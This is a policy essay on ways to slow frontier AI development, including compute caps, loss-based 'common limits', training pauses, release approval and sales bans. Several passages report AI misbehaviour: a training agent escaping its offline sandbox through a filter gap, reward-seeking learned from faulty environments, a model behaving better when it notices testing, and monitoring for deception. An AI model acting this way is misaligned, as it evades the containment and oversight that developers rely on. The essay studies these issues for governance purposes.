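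Companies will also worry about their secrets, since the auditors would see code and experiments worth billions of dollars. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, whose memories the company could wipe afterwards. Anthropic already promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

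### What customers would gain

A research cap would make computing more plentiful for customers, whereas most other ways of slowing AI make it scarcer. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute available to customers rises from 19% to 51%. Demand for Microsoft's cloud already exceeds supply, so customers would use much of this capacity, though prices would probably fall. Customers would have to wait longer for better models, as they would under any effective way of slowing AI.

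The labs' finances might improve for a while. Downing's article says that Claude earns enough to cover the cost of serving its customers, and Anthropic must pay for about $800 billion of chips it has under contract. More paying customers would help, as long as they kept coming once the models improved more slowly and rivals offered similar ones.

A percentage cap would also give laboratories a new reason to buy chips. Under a 15% cap, a laboratory that wants one more chip for research must own almost six more for other purposes, compared with half a chip when research takes 66% of its compute. If customers will pay to use those extra chips, the laboratory will want to buy them, which will increase pressure on electricity grids and memory supplies. A fixed limit on total research compute would not have this effect.

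### Losing ground to China

An American cap would not apply to Chinese labs. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) that the United States could accept this because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 15% of their compute for research and Chinese companies used 66%, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute.

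The two would be equal if the American cap were about 7%. The August minimums leave 5% for capabilities research, which would put the United States behind unless the published safety work also helped. If the nine-to-one ratio didn't change, a regulator who kept tightening a 15% cap to hold research compute flat would reach 7% in six to eight months.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States, whose compute is divided among competing companies, couldn't. If five laboratories each had a fifth of American compute, a 15% cap would leave each with less than half the research compute of a united China. This comparison understates the American position in one respect, because Chinese companies rely partly on American models and published methods, which would also improve more slowly under a cap. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about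 a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, and a cap would only slow that progress.

### Who could order it

The US government has more power to make companies disclose their compute than to limit it. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, can ask a company for more information before it lists. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) want the SEC to ask about Anthropic's dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies sell Anthropic computing power, and their cloud marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue.

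The SEC could use the same power to ask for a regular breakdown of compute. Investors have good reason to want one, since research spending determines how long a laboratory will lose money. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so it would probably not require the detail needed to enforce a cap, such as descriptions of individual safety projects. A laboratory that stayed private would not have to answer.

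No American law clearly lets a regulator tell a company how to divide its own computers between research and customers. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already make companies slow down with little preparation, but it concedes that Congress may need to approve some of its proposals, as well as an agency with the power to compel audits. It also mentions using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to control the supply of compute. Using the act to keep chips out of research would be a new interpretation, which companies could challenge in court.

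Labs could adopt a cap themselves. Verified reports would let each lab see whether the others were keeping to it, which is the main thing missing from a voluntary slowdown today. The agreement would still carry antitrust risk unless the government approved it. Anthropic published its compute figures in September without waiting for other labs, and said it would expect them to change if the industry coordinated on pacing. The figures are the company's own estimates and cover only a short period.

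## Training runs: thresholds, capability limits and pauses

A cap on research compute covers everything a laboratory does to improve its models, so auditors have to sort thousands of jobs. A single training run is easier to see, because it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks and produces a model that outsiders can test. Governments or the laboratories themselves could limit how many operations a training run may use or how capable the resulting model may be. They could also make a laboratory wait before training or deploying a model.

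### Thresholds on operations

Lawmakers have used training thresholds to decide which models need extra rules:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety report on release and tell the state about serious incidents; companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
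| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws bans a training run, no matter how large, so they delay AI very little. A threshold would slow AI significantly only if a government banned the runs above it.

Even then, 10²⁶ operations would be a loose limit. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed below it, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that many needed far less. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run.

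This also weakens existing laws. California requires a safety report when a company releases a model above the threshold, so a model that advances the frontier with 5 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't need one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

If a government banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations when the best model had taken 5 × 10²⁵, laboratories would have to make their methods five times as efficient to match that model. That would take 11 months if efficiency improved sixfold a year and 18 months if it improved threefold. Laboratories would also look for computing that the law doesn't count. The EU counts the compute a developer spends on generating synthetic training data. California's definition names the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not synthetic data. Under a definition like California's,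 a laboratory could therefore use an existing model to write better training text without counting that compute towards the limit. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that most of the gains in pretraining come from better data.

The developer counts the operations in a training run itself, and an auditor can check the total against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The count is more reliable than most measures of AI, but it is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do. OpenAI's rules reflect this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU law, relies on legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework it uses for its own decisions does not.

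### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees each word in turn and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word, averaged over the text.

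Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 10%. The three losses are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and the average is 2.07. A better model that gives the same words 6%, 50% and 20% has an average loss of 1.71. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, or the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among. It is about 7.9 for the first model and 5.5 for the second. OpenAI reports the loss as "log-perplexity".

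*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. Pachocki associates a loss of around 0.76 with OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics, though the differences between models look small.

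He sees loss as a measure that laboratories could share. It sums up general ability in one number and, unlike a benchmark, it doesn't become useless once models answer nearly every question. It can also warn of abilities nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, which can teach a model bad habits.

### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set the next limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea at once. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people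 AI can get*.

OpenAI has not proposed a number, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, the company would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 around March. At the 2022 to 2025 rate of about 0.022 a year, it would have taken one and a half to two and a half years. If laboratories want to set the first limit at the start of this range, they have only weeks to agree on it.

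Pachocki suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, looking for signs of deception or sabotage. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to a model's motives. Nobody knows how long a better method would take to develop, so the delay from the first limit is unknown too. Developers might also be tempted to declare the milestone met once waiting became expensive.

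### Reinforcement learning escapes the measure

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His strongest evidence compares OpenAI's models on an index of capabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

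OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart with almost identical losses, but o3 was far more capable, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A loss limit adopted in 2023 could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

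The fall in loss during 2026 is much steeper, so a limit would now prevent real gains, though it is harder to say how large. The METR analysis found that OpenAI's index scores had not accelerated as much as its loss, which suggests that a given improvement in loss doesn't produce a fixed improvement in ability.

### Making the number look worse

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer normally wants a low loss, but under a limit it would want to report a higher one. It could change how quickly adjustments to the model taper off at the end of training, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Kaplan argues that none of these has to make the final product worse, and that customers don't care about loss. By contrast, to make a finished model look weaker, a company would have to sell a worse one or lie about its test results.

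On OpenAI's recent trend, a developer that raised its reported loss by only 0.02 would gain about six weeks before it reached a limit.

Commenters on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Both think a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough. Stein-Perlman also objects that any limit on individual models would create the software overhang that Lifland warns about.

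Companies' figures aren't directly comparable either, partly because Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model's losses on a passage add up to 1,000, its average loss is 0.77 when the developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens but 0.59 when the developer splits it into 1,700, even though the model predicted the text equally well. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet their index scores are close, at 179.4 and 176.4. The two companies also test on different text, and Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings but OpenAI's only as the public can use them.

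Laboratories could solve much of this by measuring loss per character on the same text. An outside evaluator would have to keep that text secret and run the test, since a company that knew its contents could avoid training on similar material. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that even within OpenAI's own series, the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

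### Would a limit make training more dangerous?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller base model harder on rewards, or move some of the text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that produce rewards. A mistake in one can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want, and Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

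Kaplan supports this with automated tests of four Claude models that had the same later training. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base, scored 2.67. This is weak evidence, because with only four models from one company, it isn't possible to separate the effect of pretraining from their other differences. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the results preliminary.

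OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but notes that the monitoring models also improve. He thinks it is riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Limiting both would avoid that problem, and Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements", so the two sides are closer than they appear.

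Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add three things:

- an index of what the finished model can do
- tests of whether it can evade monitoring
- measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research people still oversee

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants to know how much of the work on new models is done by AI and whether monitoring is improving.

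These measures require access to models that the public never sees. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, about the same as Fable 5.2's. By November its best internal model had a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit resident outside evaluators. Auditing the limits would therefore cost little more than auditing a compute cap, though the evaluators would have to judge capabilities as well as count chip-hours.

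### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI has paused training twice. In summer 2026, its models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also temporarily stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters.

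Projects resumed one at a time, starting with safety research, once each met new rules on isolation from the internet and on monitoring. On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because the company wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended.

The second pause began after an AI agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found and used a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up. OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company promised not to restart until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

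OpenAI resumed training in offline environments on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when it was safe to continue. The conditions for the second restart were mostly about network security, which engineers can check in days. Gathering evidence that a model won't look for another gap would take much longer, and if OpenAI had waited for it, the pause could have lasted months.

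### What an idle day costs

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" in frontier research, but it gave no total. As a rough guide, the chips, buildings and interest for the one-gigawatt data center described earlier cost about $8.6 billion a year, or $24 million a day, whether or not it runs. Eleven idle days would cost about $260 million. OpenAI's loss per gigawatt was probably smaller, because it could use the chips to serve customers or work on weaker models.

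The monitoring may cost more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. For a gigawatt of monitored work, it would cost about $1.9 billion a year, seven times as much as the 11 idle days. OpenAI won't charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, the lost compute would set the company back between three and seven weeks, depending on how heavily better methods rely on compute. The two pauses together lasted about three and a half weeks.

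A pause by one company delays the frontier even less, because its rivals keep working. Anthropic held in August that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies' best released models were three points apart on Anthropic's index in November, so if either had stopped for a few weeks, the other would have led at about the same level.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer whose model failed a safety test would stop certain work and notify its competitors, who would stop the same kind of work. All of them would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Companies don't yet do this, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum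 speed*.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was only three months behind in December, so a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

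But delaying a training run can delay progress by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay. When the run starts in January, they will have better methods and probably more chips, so the model should be better than one started in November.

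### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Anthropic's chief executive rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He instead proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

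Lifland's model suggests that a wait delays AI more than a late training run does:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are the medians of very wide ranges. They assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models that are "significantly" more capable. If companies compared each model with the one before it, they could release a series of small improvements and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

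Waiting to use a new model for research leaves few chips idle, since the laboratory can keep its older model on research and use the new one for other work. The main drawback is that research goes more slowly than it would with the new model. Inspectors could tell from a good compute log which model did which work, but not whether an engineer had asked the new model for advice and typed the answer into a different system.

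Rivals could also gain from a wait if the company sold the new model during it, because customers, including competing laboratories, could use the model for their own research while its developer could not. The rule would have to apply to customers too, but a Chinese laboratory that got access through a disguised account would be hard to stop.

### A legal limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

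A limit on growth does not require choosing a level at which AI becomes too dangerous, but it still needs a measure, and the arguments over loss would apply here too. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points on the company's index between August and November 2026. Under a limit of 10 points a year, the same gain would have taken more than 12 months instead of three. The limit would hold back every American laboratory at once, unlike a company's voluntary pause, but it would let Chinese companies narrow the gap with American ones by as much as nine months.

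Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would be about 0.5 by then, far beyond the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities.

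## Sales: approval before release and withheld models

A limit on growth would apply inside the laboratory, while most of the AI bills now before Congress would apply later, when a company wants to let customers use a new model. Blocking sales would reduce the revenue a developer needs to buy its next chips, but it would also leave more of its current chips for research, because customers and researchers share them.

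### The model Anthropic didn't sell

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not put it on sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to give the industry time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

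Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to members of a consortium it called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and dozens of other organisations, and that Anthropic paid for their use of the model. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that some might release them without safeguards.

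Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. It instead began offering one model in two versions. Since 1 September anyone has been able to buy Claude Fable 5.1, which refuses risky requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another model. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public therefore waited at most five months for a model of this class.

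The US government itself restricted one version, Mythos 5, by placing export controls on it, and Anthropic had to cut off its customers. Notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that the company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Officials can evidently stop the sale of a model without a new law, at least for a while.

Anthropic kept growing while it withheld its best model. Its revenue run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from press reports, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and a company projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, which fell almost entirely after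 the announcement. Anthropic might have earned even more by selling Mythos Preview, but it was buying compute wherever it could, including from xAI at a reported $1.25 billion a month, so a new model would probably have taken chips from the models already on sale.

The restriction also didn't stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research. Claude was writing most of the company's code by June, but that doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed, and writing code is only part of research. According to the estimate described earlier, AI help made overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If Mythos Preview alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast, the company would have done six months' worth of research in the five months before the public could buy a similar model.

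Better evidence is scarce. Commenters on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the share of work done by AI is not very informative, because a company with capable AI takes on different work. One of them noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called better data on this question a priority for the year.

### Approval before release

The Mythos announcement had more effect on politics than on sales. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In June the president signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

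Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer reported that it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The delay an approval law causes depends on which models need approval, what counts as a release, how long the review can last and what the penalty is for ignoring the law.

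The July text of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, set its trigger at 10²⁶ operations. It counted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes as well as the original training run, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Even so, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that.

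The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was an earlier bill that would also have put a review office in the Commerce Department. It defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so a laboratory could have used an unapproved model for its own research indefinitely.

**Deadline.** Anthropic announced four Mythos models between April and November, about one every ten weeks. A 30-day review would fit between announcements, but a 90-day review would often end after the next model was ready, leaving the public at least one model behind the company's own staff.

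The law also has to specify what happens when the reviewer is late. Under a plan from OpenAI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test every frontier model before release but couldn't block any release, and a developer could go ahead once the deadline passed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. If the law instead required companies to wait for an answer, a short-staffed agency would delay every release, including those of safe models.

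**Penalty.** A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban release without federal testing and set a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's projected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is about $120 million a day. The minimum penalty would be about 1% of that, which a company could treat as a tax.

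Approval could slow development directly only if it covered a laboratory's own use of its models. Some legislators also want oversight inside the companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, said the law should require independent monitors within AI companies. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. The Act would only collect information, but a regulator would need that information to write a rule on internal use.

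### What a lab does with the chips it can't sell

A ban on all sales would be far harsher than any of these bills, and it would still speed up research at first. In Larsen and Dean's example of an unpaced laboratory, 64% of compute goes to research and 19% to ordinary customers. Moving the customers' share to research would raise research's share to 83%, giving it about 30% more compute. At fourfold annual growth, the laboratory would normally need a little over two months to gain that much. The move would put it between one and just over two months ahead, depending on how heavily progress in methods relies on compute.

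The laboratory would have good reason to switch, because it would have to pay for the chips anyway. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Including the xAI contract, it would owe about $25 billion a year even if it had no customers.

The loss of revenue matters later, when the laboratory can't buy as many new chips. After *t* years, its research compute would be:

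with sales: 64 × 4^t

without sales: 83 × g^t

Here g is the yearly growth in compute that the laboratory can still afford without customers. The result depends almost entirely on g:

| Compute growth without sales | Research compute falls behind after | Research compute after one year, compared with no ban | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 32% | 8% |
| 2× a year | 4–5 months | 65% | 32% |
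| 3× a year | 11 months | 97% | 73% |

Chips already on order would push these dates back. If deliveries continued at the old pace for six months and then stopped, the laboratory in the top row would stay ahead for eight months instead of two.

A short sales ban could therefore do the opposite of what its supporters wanted. If a laboratory could still triple its compute every year, a six-month ban would leave it with more research compute throughout, and it could then resume sales.

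### What Anthropic's sales pay for

The row that applies depends on how much of a laboratory's growth its customers finance. Compute cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its share offering. If the second quarter matched the company's projection, revenue in that period was $15.7 billion, almost 1.8 times as much. Since serving customers took less than a third of the compute, Anthropic would have given up more than $5 of revenue for every dollar of compute it moved from customers to research.

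Futurum points out that Anthropic reports its sales gross, which makes them look larger than those of competitors that report net. Sales also have to cover salaries and other costs. Still, they were clearly large enough to pay for the chips Anthropic was using.

Anthropic's sales weren't large enough to pay for everything it planned to use. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that the company had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating any cumulative free cash flow, and Futurum reports that Anthropic projected positive cash flow only by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic can make an operating profit and still need investors to cover a cash shortfall, because it pays for some equipment long before it counts the cost against its profits.

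If Anthropic had no customers, the $65 billion it raised in its spring funding round would pay for a year and a half of compute at the current rate of nearly $40 billion a year. That would keep its existing chips running but wouldn't pay for growth. This puts the company close to the top row of the table. To do better, it would need new investors who expected the ban to end. Its existing backers might also be less willing to invest, since its largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, are also its largest commercial partners. InterCapital reports that up to $20 billion of Amazon's planned investment depends on milestones, which Anthropic might miss without sales.

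Google is closer to the bottom row because of its advertising income, and there a ban on selling AI makes little difference for a year. A ban that covered every company equally would therefore probably put Google or Meta in the lead, just as a limit on investment would.

The cost per month of delay varies just as widely. Anthropic's customers were paying at a rate of $47 billion a year in May, so they would lose at least that much value from a year without its models. In the top row, Anthropic would end the year 4 to 10 months behind, at a cost of roughly $5–11 billion per month of delay. In the bottom row, it would end the year at most a week behind, at a cost of around $200 billion per month of delay.

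### Taxes and lawsuits

A tax on AI use would cut revenue without stopping sales. In 2025, Amodei suggested to Axios that the government take perhaps 3% of what a company earns each time someone uses a model. He wanted to share the wealth from AI, not slow AI down.

At Anthropic's May run rate, a 3% tax would raise $1.4 billion a year. If the company cut its compute spending by that much, it would fall four to nine days behind. A 30% tax would take $14 billion, about a third of its compute spending, and set it back roughly one and a half to four months, provided investors didn't make up the loss.

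Who pays the tax depends on whether chips are scarce. While demand exceeds supply, companies already charge as much as customers are willing to pay, so most of the tax would come out of the companies' own income. Once chips became plentiful, companies could pass more of the tax on to customers. Customers would then buy less, and the companies could use the idle chips for research. A tax on research compute, like the one felipecalerof proposes, would avoid that problem.

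One advantage of the tax over a ban is that the government could return the revenue to households or spend it on safety research, so the real cost is mainly the value of whatever customers stop using.

Legal liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

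Suppose a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's revenue, or $12 million a day, and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident that 30 more days of testing would prevent. Waiting would cost the company $360 million in sales, while releasing at once would cost it $100 million in expected liability, so it releases. It would wait if the chance of an accident were above 3.6%. Liability delays only the riskiest releases, so it costs little in lost sales but does little to slow AI in general.

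Liability also works badly for the largest dangers. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse accident costs it nothing extra. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would then pay some of the cost in advance, but courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been.

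However, liability can apply to accidents that an approval law for sales would miss. OpenAI's models were involved in the breach at Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the strongest of them. A regulator that reviewed only releases would have had no say, but Hugging Face could have sued under a liability law that covered a developer's own use of its models.

### What customers and rivals would do

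Delaying one new model harms users much less than banning sales, because they can keep using the old ones. Businesses account for about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, according to InterCapital, and many would postpone an upgrade. Users would lose the most in work that only the newest models do well enough, such as solving hard problems in biology.

Some customers would switch to models that the law didn't cover. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models in December. A 90-day review that applied only to American companies would erase almost all of that lead in the market, so customers could choose between an approved American model and a downloadable Chinese one of about the same ability. Congress could require approval for foreign models too, and American cloud companies would probably obey, but it would be much harder to stop people from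 running copies they already had.

Restricting access also makes distillation harder, because a few hundred vetted organisations are much easier to monitor than millions of accounts. An approval rule could therefore widen the gap between the laboratories, even while narrowing the gap between the products on sale. A wider lead would give American companies a little more room to slow down.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview caused no delay, measured in months, since Anthropic kept working. It did give defenders a head start. Several Glasswing members make operating systems and browsers, so their fixes reach everyone who installs updates. In October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills by about November, giving the members roughly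 half a year to find and fix the worst flaws.

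## Valuation: the funding squeeze of autumn 2026

A developer that spends more than it earns depends on what investors think it will earn later. In the autumn of 2026, investors became much more demanding without any government asking them to. The episode is the best recent evidence on whether falling valuations slow AI.

### From CoreWeave to Anthropic

Money was still plentiful early in the year. In February, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). In September, it set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were also pressing for investment-grade credit ratings, which would give both companies access to the main corporate bond market (Rao, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

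The trouble started with CoreWeave, the leading neocloud, whose shares fell about 15.5% on 14 October. The next day the yield on some of its bonds passed 16%, a level that usually signals distress, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). CoreWeave owes about $50 billion. The price of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. That price also compensates sellers of the insurance for taking on risk, so the real chance was probably lower.

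Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no clear trigger for the tremors. They noted that a bad inflation report had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30% that morning. Yields that month were the highest since 2002, so part of the squeeze had nothing to do with AI.

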